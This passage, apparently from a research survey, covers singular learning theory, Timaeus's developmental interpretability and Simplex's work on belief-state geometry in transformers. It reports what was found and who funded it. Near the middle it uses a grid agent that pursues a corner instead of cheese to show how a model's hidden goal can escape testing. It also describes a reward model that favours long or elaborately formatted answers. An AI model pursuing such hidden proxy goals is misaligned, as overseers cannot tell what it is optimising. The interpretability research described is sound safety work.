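Joar Skalse, an alignment researcher, attended the June workshop and came away unconvinced. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, accepted Watanabe's theorems but denied that they explain why neural networks do well on new data. A low λ means that many settings lie close to a function, which does not make the function simple. He imagined a learner with 15 parameters and the formula

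f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

Suppose the learner's only data point is f(1) = 1. The constant function 1 and x⁴ both fit. The learner can produce x⁴ by setting θ₁ to 1 and one factor in each of the other products to 0, but it needs five numbers whose product is 1 to produce the constant. Skalse concluded that x⁴ has the lower λ, so a Bayesian learner would prefer the more complicated function.

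Skalse's conclusion holds, but for a different reason, so the example needs a small correction. If one compares functions over a range of x, each of the five coefficients adds ½ to λ, so λ is 5/2 near both functions. The multiplicity, however, reaches 11 near x⁴ and only 7 near the constant. This difference favours x⁴ by 4 log log n, which is nearly 8 at n = 1000.

Lau and colleagues later gave a cleaner example of their own:

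f(x) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x)

Here f₁ is a simple function, f₂ is a random table of values, and w lies between 0 and 1. Near w = 1, which gives f₁, λ is ½. Near w = 0, which gives f₂, the loss is extremely flat and λ is 1/16. They agreed with Skalse that a preference for low λ cannot by itself explain why networks favour simple functions.

Skalse also objected to the assumption of unlimited data, since classical theory already explains why learners do well in that case. He further objected that the theory requires a smooth (strictly, an analytic) loss, which networks with ReLU do not have. If the loss is min(|x|, |y|), the good settings again form a cross, but its arms have the same width everywhere. The arms of the w₁²w₂² cross widen towards the centre, and the posterior concentrates there because of the extra room.

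Murfet replied at length under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. He thought SLT came close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can predict well at all. He agreed that it was far from solving the harder problem of why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. He had met people at the Berkeley workshop who thought that harder problem was already solved, and he called Skalse's criticism of SLT's publicity fair. He thought the theory was mainly valuable for understanding phase transitions, and Skalse agreed that it could help there.

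Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, defended the theory more firmly. λ depends on how parameters map to functions, though Skalse had written that the theory ignores this map. That dependence is why such an odd formula gives odd results. Forré thought the theory gave a satisfying answer about Bayesian learners, and that people in deep learning were asking about something else.

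Another commenter suggested why low λ and simplicity might go together in real networks. The graph of a small ReLU network is a line made of straight pieces. When two neighbouring pieces line up, the joint between them can slide without changing the function. A function with fewer bends leaves more joints free to move, so more parameter settings produce it. Skalse thought this was probably true of neural networks. This argument is the best of the replies because it concerns how networks actually work, but it only supports a tendency, and no theorem yet turns it into a prediction.

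The worry about limited data remains. Dmitry Vaintrob argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that with so many parameters, the formula's error could be enormous at realistic amounts of data. The toy model has only 18 parameters, so its success at n = 600 is weak evidence against his argument.

### Does gradient descent behave like a Bayesian?

A Bayesian learner weighs all parameter settings at once, while gradient descent follows a single path and can get stuck, as it apparently did at the pentagon. Skalse did not consider this a serious problem for SLT, because he thought the two methods gave similar results in practice. Murfet thought they differed more. One commenter cited modular addition, where networks sometimes memorise the examples even though a general solution exists.

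Several researchers have since tried to close the gap. Gradient descent on small random batches is noisy, and under certain assumptions it behaves like a sampler from a modified posterior. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) lists some of these assumptions, including batches much smaller than the dataset and noise that varies slowly across parameter space. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) compare late training to a fluid seeping through porous rock. They find that, with reasonable settings, training ends up close to a modified posterior that accounts for which regions it can reach.

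In *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, Larsson (2026) studied how noisy descent moves along the bottom of a valley. The loss w₁²w₂² is lowest along the two axes, and the valley around each axis widens towards the origin, where they cross. Noise therefore tends to push the parameters towards the origin, more strongly as they get closer. Larsson's rough calculation suggests that with very small steps they reach it and stay there. The origin is the most singular point, so descent would end where the Bayesian posterior concentrates. His theorems extend this picture to all analytic losses, but they do not prove that the descent itself behaves this way in the limit. They also assume equal noise in every direction, which real training does not have, and they exclude ReLU.

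*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) still calls the link between singular learning theory and ordinary training conjectural. Levine lists this link among the open problems he offers to mathematicians who have never worked on AI safety.

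## 2023–2026: Timaeus and developmental interpretability

Nobody had proved that ordinary training follows the Bayesian theory, so Timaeus looked for experimental evidence. When it launched in October 2023, Timaeus named its main programme *developmental interpretability*, the study of how structure forms in a network during training. The hypothesis was that networks learn in stages, each adding new internal structure, and that SLT measurements can detect these stages even when the loss does not show them. If dangerous capabilities or values also form this way, developers could look for them during training as well as in the finished model.

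According to the founders, the strongest objection was that sudden transitions occur in training but nobody knew how common they were, and a capability that builds up gradually might never show up as one. Timaeus planned to start with small systems, where it could establish whether transitions existed at all.

### Stages in small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with two attention layers, no MLP layers and about 3 million parameters, a type of model in which Elhage and colleagues had found induction heads. Hoogland and Wang's team estimated the LLC throughout training and marked a boundary wherever the curve levelled off. They then looked for changes in the model that matched the five resulting stages.

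Up to step 900, the model learned which token tends to follow which. Between steps 900 and 6,500, it learned common phrases of three or four tokens and began to use the order of the tokens. By step 8,500, heads that attend to the previous token had formed. By step 17,000, induction heads had formed too, and the model had become better at using earlier text to predict later text. The team found no significant change in the last stage.

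A second model, with about 50,000 parameters, was trained to predict a number from examples given earlier in the same sequence. At first it predicted zero regardless of the examples, which is the best guess without them, and then it learned to use them. Later it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. At the same time, many weights in its final layers went to zero and the LLC fell.

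The match between the boundaries and the known structures is evidence because the LLC estimate uses no information about induction heads. By contrast, Nanda and colleagues had to understand their addition mechanism before they could track its formation. Repeat runs also gave similar boundaries. But the team looked for matching changes after drawing the boundaries, in a kind of model whose circuits were already familiar, which makes a match easier to find. The result also shows only that changes in the LLC coincide with changes in the model's structure. In some stages the LLC fell, whereas in a typical Bayesian transition it rises as the loss falls.

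### One attention head at a time

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) measured parts of the same kind of model separately, because a single number for a whole model cannot show where a change happened. They let only one head's weights vary, measured the loss on a different kind of text, or did both.

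These refined coefficients do not add up to the coefficient of the whole. For example, when two weights u and v have the loss (u + v)², fixing either one at 0 leaves the square of the other, which has an LLC of ½. When both can vary, a change in u can cancel a change in v, so the LLC of the pair is also ½. Two heads that do the same job can therefore each look important when measured alone.

The heads' curves started out similar and then separated. A standard clustering algorithm grouped the curves by shape, and the groups matched the heads' types, such as induction heads and previous-token heads. Among the second-layer heads, those with high coefficients tended to have memorised many common phrases, while those with low coefficients followed simple rules such as matching brackets.

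At the end of training, two induction heads had almost the same coefficient on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher value on computer code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. As expected, removing it did most harm on text full of punctuation and special characters. The team also used the measurements to find a previously unknown circuit, in which heads in both layers work together to predict longer phrases. These results are more useful than the stages, because the team drew new hypotheses from the coefficient and then confirmed them with another method. They trusted the ranking of the estimates but not their exact values.

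### From a general solution to a memorised one

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) used SLT to explain why a network might learn a good general method and then abandon it. They trained a transformer with 2.65 million parameters on sequences of 16 pairs (x, y), where x was a list of eight numbers and y was a weighted sum of them plus noise. The eight weights made up a "task", and each sequence used one task from a fixed set of M. The transformer had to predict each y from the pairs before it.

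It could do this either by memorising the M tasks and working out which one was in use, or by estimating the weights directly from the examples, a standard method called ridge regression. Ridge regression is slightly less accurate on the M training tasks but also works on new ones.

Models trained on 128 tasks or fewer ended up memorising those tasks, while models trained on 362 or more ended up using something close to ridge regression. With between 16 and 128 tasks, the models first moved towards ridge regression during training and then away from it, so their errors on new tasks fell and later rose again.

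In the free energy formula, a more accurate but more complex solution wins once there is enough data. If memorising lowers the loss by Δℓ and raises the LLC by Δλ, the two solutions are equal when

n / log n = Δλ / Δℓ

If Δℓ is 0.01 and Δλ is 10, the switch comes at about n = 9,100. With more tasks, memorising them is harder and gains less. If Δℓ falls to 0.001 and Δλ rises to 20, the switch comes at about n = 250,000, and a model may finish training before then.

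The measurements mostly fitted this account. As M grew, the difference in loss shrank and the LLC of the memorising models rose, passing that of ridge regression at about the point where the detour began. But above 32 tasks the LLC unexpectedly stopped rising. The theory also implies that every model should eventually memorise, but the models with the most tasks never left ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues could not tell whether they had trained too briefly, the models were too small, or gradient descent differs from Bayesian learning here. Other researchers had already observed the detour, so SLT explained a known effect rather than predicting a new one.

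### An agent that looks for cheese

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards instead of examples of correct answers. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends the free energy formula to this case, replacing the loss with *regret*, the difference between the best possible expected reward and the agent's own. The theorem assumes that no single attempt can beat the best expected reward from its starting position. This assumption holds in a world without chance, provided the agent could in principle learn the best policy. It can fail in a game with luck, because a bad player sometimes does better than the best player's average.

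The test was a small grid in which a mouse had to find cheese. In the main example, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The mouse first learned to move up or left at random. It then took a fixed route towards the top left, passing through the cheese if it could. Finally, it learned to go straight to the cheese. Each time the behavior changed, regret dropped sharply and the LLC rose. In the last stage, the LLC slowly declined while the behavior stayed the same.

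This toy example shows why stages might matter for safety. If a tester always put the cheese in the corner, a mouse that heads for the corner would do as well as one that heads for the cheese. Their LLCs differ, so the tester could notice that the two mice work differently, but could not tell from the LLCs what either one is looking for.

### Susceptibilities, or spectroscopy

In physics, a susceptibility measures how strongly a material responds to a small push, such as how much its magnetisation changes in a magnetic field. Timaeus applied the idea to networks, where the push is to give one training example z slightly more weight. Let φ be some property of the network, such as a measurement on one attention head. Its susceptibility is

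χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ_z − L)

where ℓ_z is the loss on z and L is the average loss. The covariance runs over parameter settings that a random walk visits near the trained one, as in LLC estimation.

Suppose the walk visits only two settings. In the first, φ is 1 and the loss on z is 0.1 below average. In the second, φ is 3 and the loss on z is 0.1 above average. The covariance is 0.1, so χ is −0.1. The researcher learns, without retraining the network, that giving z more weight lowers φ, because it favours the first setting, where the loss on z is lower.

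Garrett Baker and colleagues introduced the method in *Structural Inference* (2025), using a transformer with 3 million parameters. They measured how each head responds to many tokens, and the main patterns in the responses separated known parts of the model, including the induction circuit. They considered sampling quality the main limitation. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) follows these responses through training. It reports the same induction circuit and a previously unknown structure, the "spacing fin", which seems to count spacing tokens. Models trained from different random starting points developed in similar ways.

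In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia-14M, an open model with 14 million parameters. They calculated responses for 780,000 tokens in context and found 510 clusters. The method groups tokens by their function as well as their identity. An asterisk that means multiplication falls into a different cluster from one that marks italics, and the variable names h, u and y share a cluster when they follow a multiplication sign.

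About half of the clusters, 259, matched a feature that a sparse autoencoder had found. This is encouraging but fairly weak confirmation, because the autoencoder came from a different model, Pythia-70M. The clusters also held together in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. But when Gordon and colleagues searched the larger models directly, they found only 241 to 358 clusters, even though larger models have presumably learned more patterns. Sampling is harder in larger models, which may be part of the reason.

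### What worked at a billion parameters

In early 2025, Timaeus announced that its main methods now worked on models with billions of parameters. It also said that a few hundred samples often gave consistent measurements, but measurements can be consistent and still be wrong. Researchers later applied the methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) provided an outside test from the University of California, Los Angeles, in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They studied how a billion-parameter model performs a simple task, closing nested brackets. Before measuring any geometry, they identified the 26 of its 144 heads and MLP layers that perform the task. When they removed information about the open brackets from the components that write it, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing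 the same amount of random information made little difference.

At the end of training, the components' LLC estimates had a rank correlation of 0.64 with their importance, but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. Across 154 saved versions of the model, changes in a component's average curvature tracked changes in its importance, with a median correlation of 0.51. Much of this was a trend shared by the whole model, since comparing a component's curvature with the importance of the typical component gave 0.50.

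Ji and colleagues also found that the standard sampling method moved each weight by several times its usual size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer measuring the area near the trained model. When they kept the samples close enough to preserve the predictions, ordinary curvature accounted for nearly the whole estimate, and the next correction was typically about 0.03% of it. Statisticians can measure curvature without SLT, so this test gives little sign that SLT added anything. SLT did add something in the small regression model, where Hoogland and colleagues had found stage boundaries that curvature measurements missed, but Ji and colleagues' test was larger and more independent.

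### Did the safety applications arrive?

Timaeus planned to finish two projects with the UK AI Security Institute by April 2025. One would try to tell whether a model passes a test by memorising or by generalising. The other would study how far a model's weights can be compressed, which affects how easily a thief could smuggle them out. That year, Timaeus also hoped to demonstrate safety improvements for frontier models within 6 to 12 months, and to scale its methods to models with tens or even hundreds of billions of parameters.

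The first paper on susceptibilities appeared in April 2025, as planned, but the goal for frontier models was not met. In January 2026 Gordon and colleagues wrote that nobody had demonstrated susceptibility analysis at frontier scale. Neither of the two projects with the institute seems to have become a main line of work, since by then Timaeus listed only spectroscopy and a method called *patterning* as its research areas.

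Patterning runs the susceptibility calculation backwards. A researcher chooses a change in the model and works out how to reweight the training data to produce it. Suppose each unit of extra weight on one example changes a loss by −0.3, each unit on another changes it by −0.1, and the researcher wants a change of −1. Of the many combinations that would work, the method picks the smallest in Euclidean norm, which adds 3 units to the first example and 1 to the second.

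In September 2026, *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reported the first practical application, which was to a reward model. A reward model scores answers so that developers can train a chatbot to earn high scores. These models often give higher scores to long or elaborately formatted answers, even wrong ones. The team used Gemma 2 9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, and tried to improve its performance on test questions where style is misleading and worsen it on those where style happens to help.

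Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on questions where style is misleading and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% where it helps. The gap between the two shrank from 45 points to 17, so the model clearly relied less on style, but its average accuracy slipped from 66.9% to 66.4%. The team also took its targets from the same benchmark it used to measure success, and accuracy on a separate benchmark fell by 1.4 points. A rival method based on sparse autoencoders had a reported gain of up to 13.2 points on the misleading questions with another model.

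Even so, this was a useful result on a real problem. The weights also reduced the bias in a 27-billion-parameter model without any new calculation, which would save a lot of computing. But the team had not measured susceptibilities in that larger model, so this was not the scaling Timaeus had promised.

### Timaeus as an employer

All four founders had trained in mathematics or theoretical physics. Daniel Murfet, the Melbourne mathematician, was research director. Jesse Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden had master's degrees in theoretical physics from Amsterdam and had worked at a health-technology startup and an algorithmic trading firm. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a doctoral student at University College London, had a background in mathematics.

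They began with about $145,000, nearly all of it from one crowdfunded grant. By early 2025 Timaeus had eight people, expected to grow to as many as twelve, and about $2.5 million for the year, slightly more than MIRI spent in all of 2017. In April 2026 Timaeus described itself as a team of about 20, with hubs in Berkeley, Melbourne and London and funding from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the UK AI Security Institute and others.

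Its advertisements show how the jobs changed:

| Date | Posts | Pay | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 2 research assistants | From $35 an hour | Six-month contract, no benefits |
| Early 2025 | 1 research lead, 2 scientists, 1 engineer | $70,000–140,000 a year | Full-time |
| September 2025 | 1 engineer | $70,000–140,000 a year | Full-time |
| January 2026 | Scientists and engineers, number not given | $50–100 an hour | Contracts tied to grants of 6–12 months |
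| April 2026 | 3 scientists, 1 engineer | $80,000–200,000 a year | Employee or contractor |

Pay rose considerably, but job security did not improve steadily. In January 2026 Timaeus could not promise that contracts would continue after the grants ran out. In April it offered a choice between benefits and 30% more pay as a contractor.

For most of this period, applicants to Timaeus needed to be good at running experiments. In July 2024 Timaeus required strong programming skills and treated knowledge of SLT as a bonus. From early 2025 on, it stated in every advertisement that "in-depth familiarity with singular learning theory (SLT) is not required". This made sense because few people knew the theory and a good mathematician could learn it on the job, but it also suggests that much of the work did not depend on SLT. The September 2025 advertisement was for an engineer to build research infrastructure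 and scale experiments to models with around 100 billion parameters.

Timaeus did not advertise a separate role for a theorist until April 2026. It asked for someone comfortable proving theorems, with a graduate degree, preferably a doctorate, in mathematics, mathematical physics or theoretical computer science; programming was just a plus. The other two types of scientist it wanted were an experimentalist and a specialist in sampling methods, so probably only one of the four posts was for someone who mainly wanted to do theory.

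Timaeus already had a theory team, with members from fields such as algebraic geometry and statistical physics, but did not publish the team's size. If a quarter of the 20 people at Timaeus worked mainly on theory, that would be five jobs, half of the ten lost in agent foundations at MIRI. Many of the others probably also used their mathematics, since every scientist there needed a strong mathematical background.

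In the April advertisement, Timaeus also said that AI assistants already did calculations, wrote code and ran experiments, and that the hard part was now checking their results. It therefore favoured people who had supervised graduate students or shown skill in directing AI, which may suit an experienced mathematician better than a recent graduate. Timaeus was also launching a fellowship for tenured academics who wanted to keep their university posts.

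### The Melbourne group and its collaborators

Much of the early expertise came from the University of Melbourne. In October 2023 the group there consisted of Murfet, the statistician Susan Wei and five doctoral students, one shared with a university in Paris. Doctoral places pay people to do research, but these students might well have done doctorates in mathematics anyway. Murfet listed Melbourne as his affiliation in January 2025 and Timaeus a year later. Wei moved to Monash University.

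No other employer seems to have hired a whole team for developmental interpretability. Timaeus listed 13 outside collaborators at its launch, including Wei and the five Melbourne students. Ten had university positions, including a mathematical physicist in Madrid and a mathematician in Amsterdam. The other three were independent researchers. Two of these, Zach Furman and Liam Carroll, later gave Timaeus as their affiliation on papers, so Timaeus probably gave them posts in AI safety that they had not had before. In June 2026, researchers from Timaeus helped launch Resolution, where Murfet and Wang published the work on reward models.

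## From 2024: computational mechanics and belief-state geometry

Timaeus's measurements can detect a change in a network's structure without showing what the new structure represents. Computational mechanics, a branch of physics, approaches the problem from the data. It studies what an optimal predictor of a random process must remember, which gives researchers something definite to look for inside a network. By 2024 Adam Shai, a neuroscientist, and Paul Riechers, a physicist, had founded Simplex to apply computational mechanics to AI.

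### What a predictor must remember

Computational mechanics grew out of chaos theory. Even with exact equations of motion, nobody can predict a chaotic system for long, so physicists began to study the limits of prediction. Riechers explained the field's central rule to Daniel Filan in *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*. If two pasts lead to the same probabilities for the entire future, a predictor can discard whatever distinguishes them.

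In a sequence made of triples of bits, suppose the first two bits of each triple are random, and the third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but a predictor must still store it because the third bit depends on it. After the third bit arrives, the predictor can discard all three.

A predictor usually cannot see the state of the process it is predicting. A *hidden Markov model* (HMM) is a process that moves at random among hidden states and emits a token at each step, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. The predictor's *belief state* is its probability distribution over the hidden states, given the tokens it has seen so far.

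Suppose there are two hidden states, each of which persists with probability 0.9. The first emits a 1 with probability 0.8, and the second with probability 0.3. Otherwise they emit a 0. An observer who starts at even odds and sees a 1 applies Bayes' rule:

P(first state) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73

The process may then switch before the next token, so the belief becomes

0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1 ≈ 0.68

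The observer now expects another 1 with probability 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.3 ≈ 0.64. A 1 would raise the belief in the first state to 0.78, and a 0 would lower it to 0.40.

Both steps fit into one formula. For each token x, let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a matrix whose entry (i, j) is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. If the row vector η is the current belief, the next one is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

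where **1** is a column of ones. In the example the numerator is (0.375, 0.175) and the denominator is their sum, 0.55, which gives 0.68 and 0.32 again.

### From beliefs to fractals

After one token, the observer's belief in the first state is either 0.28 or 0.68. After two, it is 0.18, 0.40, 0.51 or 0.78. The number of possible beliefs doubles with each token, and in the long run they fill the range from 0.13 to 0.85. The belief never gets closer to certainty than that, because there is always a chance that the process has just switched states.

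If the tokens are more informative, so that the first state emits a 1 with probability 0.95 and the second with probability 0.05, the long-run range is roughly 0.10 to 0.90. A 1 takes any belief in that range to between 0.65 and 0.90, and a 0 takes it to between 0.10 and 0.35, which leaves a hole between 0.35 and 0.65. Each of the two remaining pieces is a distorted copy of the whole, so each has a hole of its own, and so on without end. The set of long-run beliefs is therefore a fractal, a shape that contains smaller copies of itself at every scale.

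With three hidden states, a belief is three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents complete ignorance. The triangle and its higher-dimensional equivalents are called *simplexes*. The reachable beliefs can form an intricate pattern inside the triangle, even though the process generating the tokens has only three states. Predicting a process can therefore take far more memory than generating it.

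### The 2024 experiment

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether a trained network contains such a pattern. Their main process, Mess3, has three hidden states, each with its own token (A, B or C). At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the other two with probability 0.05 each, then emits a token. Each state emits its own token with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075.

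If an observer who knows nothing sees an A, their belief becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If a B follows, it becomes (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). Seeing B and then A would instead give (0.59, 0.36, 0.05). Plotting the beliefs for all sequences produces a fractal of nested triangles that looks like a Sierpinski triangle.

The team trained a small transformer to predict the next token in Mess3 sequences. It had four layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers, and the training data contained neither the hidden states nor the beliefs. For every possible input of up to ten tokens, the team recorded the activations a in the final residual stream and calculated the correct belief b. They then fitted a single linear map to all of them:

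b ≈ Wa + c

The fitted points reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

Two checks suggest that the linear map could not have produced the fractal from just any data, despite the freedom that 64 input numbers give it. When the team fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%, the error was about the same. When they shuffled the beliefs so that they no longer matched the inputs, the map put every point near the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, as the network's predictions improved.

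Mess3 has a weakness as a test, though. One can calculate an observer's belief from the next-token probabilities alone, so any network that predicts well must contain the belief in some form. The team's other process, the sequence of triples described above, avoids this problem. An observer who does not know where the triples begin has 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's representations of these beliefs closely matched the true distances between the beliefs (R² = 0.95) and poorly matched the distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

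This result is more important because the network kept distinctions that made no difference to its next prediction, but the evidence is less clear-cut. The geometry appeared only when the team joined the activations of all the layers, which gave the linear map several times as many numbers to work with, and the shuffling test was run on Mess3 instead.

The theory does not strictly require any of this. A result published in 2001 implies that a recurrent network, which carries one running state forward, must keep in that state all the information that bears on the entire future. Shai and colleagues acknowledged that this implication is "much less obvious" for a transformer, because it can access earlier tokens. At a hackathon in June 2024, Rick Goldstein chose a transformer's weights by hand so that it predicted the triples perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The linear representation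 in trained networks is therefore an experimental finding that still needs an explanation. The 2024 experiments also did not establish whether the network uses the beliefs to make its predictions.

### How attention builds the shape

Bayesian updating goes one token at a time, and each belief depends on the one before. An attention head instead reads all the earlier positions at once and adds up what it finds. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out the best that such a head could do. It can treat each past token as a separate piece of evidence and add the corrections:

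P(state now) + Σ_s [P(state now | token at s) − P(state now)]

In Mess3, if x is the probability of moving to each of the other states, a token's correction is multiplied by 1 − 3x, an eigenvalue of the process's transition matrix, for each step into the past. In the paper's main example, x is 0.15 and each state emits its own token with probability 0.6, so the factor is 0.55. An A that has just appeared raises the probability of its state from 0.33 to 0.60, a gain of 0.27. An A one step earlier adds 0.15, and one two steps earlier adds 0.08. For three As in a row, adding these gains to 0.33 gives 0.83, whereas Bayes' rule gives 0.79.

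These slightly wrong beliefs form their own fractal, which should be visible between the attention and MLP layers. Piotrowski and colleagues found it there using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most and needs no information about beliefs. The MLP layer then transforms this fractal into the correct one. The attention weights also fell with distance by the predicted factor, almost regardless of the tokens. This is stronger evidence than the 2024 fit because it didn't require fitting a map to the expected answer.

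The theory also predicts when one head will not be enough. If x is 0.4, the process stays in its state with probability only 0.2, and the factor is −0.2. An A one step ago is then evidence *against* its state, while an A two steps ago is weak evidence for it. Attention weights cannot be negative, so a single head cannot produce these alternating signs, but two heads can if one adds and the other subtracts. In the experiments, networks with one head represented the beliefs incompletely and predicted worse, and a second head solved the problem. Without the theory, a researcher who found the two opposed heads would have been unlikely to guess why the network needed them.

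The analysis covers one-layer networks and a single family of processes. It works best when each state emits its own token with probability between 0.2 and 0.6. The original experiment used 0.85, which is outside that range. At that value, the corrections for a long run of As add up to a "probability" well above 1, so the worse match is unsurprising.

### Worlds made of parts

A language model's residual stream has a few thousand dimensions, too few to hold the full simplex of beliefs over the situations a text might describe. Shai and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the full simplex would not fit even for a board game. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) proposes that if the world consists of parts that are independent of each other given the tokens, a predictor can keep a separate belief about each part. With N parts of three states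 each, a joint belief takes 3ᴺ − 1 numbers, while separate beliefs take 2N. For 20 parts, that is about 3.5 billion numbers compared with 40.

To test this, the team ran five small processes side by side and gave every combination of their outputs its own token, 432 in all. Nothing in the data indicated that each token stood for five separate outputs. A joint belief about all five processes would have varied in 242 dimensions, while separate beliefs about each would have varied in 10 altogether. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activations. This network's residual stream had only 120 dimensions, too few for the joint belief, but networks with 480 gave similar results.

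The team then replaced some of the tokens with random ones. An observer cannot tell which tokens are genuine, and each genuine token carries information about all five parts, so beliefs about the parts become correlated and tracking them separately loses information. The networks' representations still shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, though with heavy noise they later expanded again, which improved predictions. Transformers therefore seem biased towards representing the parts separately even when this is slightly inaccurate, which is encouraging for the hope of finding small, readable pieces in a large model.

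In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to agents that react to each other. They proved that one can describe any pair of linked sequences as the behavior of two such agents, and that an observer who starts with separate beliefs about the agents can keep them separate. In a transformer trained on two interacting agents, linear maps recovered both beliefs with an R² of at least 0.992.

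They also overwrote the network's belief about one agent with a belief taken from a different sequence. The predictions moved about 98% of the way to what Bayes' rule gives for the altered beliefs, so in this network, at least, the beliefs help produce the predictions. The intervention did not work for every process they tried, and merging some tokens could eliminate the reduction in dimensions.

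### From known processes to language

The main doubt about this research is whether transformers that track beliefs about a toy process do the same with ordinary text. The processes used in 2024 had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. The experimenters wrote these processes themselves, whereas nobody knows the hidden states behind English.

Shai and colleagues replied in 2024 with a formal argument that any dataset of token sequences can be described by an HMM, provided the HMM may have infinitely many states. This is true, but it makes the theory much less convincing. The Mess3 experiment was persuasive because the team could calculate the fractal in advance, and nobody can do that for an unknown process of unlimited size. Experiments on larger models and more realistic text have provided a better reply.

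A large model reading an unfamiliar sequence has to infer both what kind of process produced it and that process's current state. Simplex illustrated this in July 2025 with 29 coins, whose chances of heads run from 1/30 to 29/30. Before the first toss of the fair coin, a model that has learned to predict all 29 gives heads a probability of ½, and its expected loss is 1 bit, the lowest possible. After one head, it should put more weight on the coins that favour heads and give another head a probability of 0.66, which raises its expected loss to 1.07 bits. The loss then falls again as the model sees more tosses. Simplex observed this temporary rise in trained networks.

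*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six openly available language models, with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters, for the same kind of inference. The researchers prompted the models with 20,000 letters generated by one of 40 HMMs, most of them designed for the study and so unlikely to have been in the training data. Linear maps recovered the correct beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 across models and processes. The maps failed almost completely with shuffled beliefs. Replacing the beliefs at the last ten positions shifted the models' predictions to match the new beliefs, while inserting random ones did not.

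The high scores are hard to interpret on their own, because activations from much simpler sequences, in which each letter depended at most on the one before, often gave surprisingly high scores too. The gap between the two is more informative, and it was larger for the processes where the theory predicts a larger gap. Balcells and colleagues had also chosen processes that the models predicted well and whose belief states form distinctive shapes. The smallest model did worse on several of the tests.

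The prompts were still strings of Fs, Qs and Vs. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) hid a known variable in prose instead. A language model wrote the text while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions. At each token, the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a smaller, 110-million-parameter model on the text alone.

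A linear map recovered the correct beliefs from the smaller model with an R² of 0.49. A control model, trained on text in which the active direction could jump to any of the other seven, scored 0.41 on the same passages. Most of the score therefore comes from recognising which direction is active, and only the remaining 0.08 is evidence that the model had learned how the variable moves. The two models scored the same before the first switch in each document, where knowing the ring cannot help, which supports this interpretation.

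In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for beliefs that no one had deliberately built into Gemma-2-9B, running the model on ordinary web text. The method groups a sparse autoencoder's features and looks for groups whose combined activity fills a triangle or a shape with four corners. Such a shape can also arise without the model holding a mixture of beliefs, if each feature covers a different part of the same range of contexts. Levinson therefore checked whether a point's position in the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature in the group. Of 13 candidate groups, five passed on at least one of two sets of samples, and none of three random groups did.

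Levinson could test only one of the five groups by steering the model with it, because an automated judge too rarely recognised text from the corners of the other four. The tested group seemed to track whether a text was in the first, second or third person. Its steering score was 0.42, but one of the random groups scored 0.36, and the judge could not reliably recognise text from the second-person corner. Levinson rightly called the findings preliminary. The theory has carried over well from small networks to large ones, but there is still very little evidence that it describes how large networks process ordinary language.

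### Simplex as an employer

Shai has a doctorate from Caltech and spent more than a decade in neuroscience. As a postdoc he trained rats to perform tasks and recorded their neural activity. He says in *Understanding intelligence* (Mahalingam, 2025) that ChatGPT stunned him, and that he studied the transformer architecture but could not see how it produced such behavior. Riechers has a doctorate in theoretical physics and a master's degree in electrical and computer engineering from the University of California, Davis. He then spent five years as a research fellow in Singapore, according to MATS, and turned down a tenure-track post in physics to work on AI safety.

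Riechers needed to learn less new theory than most people who move into AI safety. He had published on computational mechanics for years, and several equations in Simplex's papers come from that earlier work.

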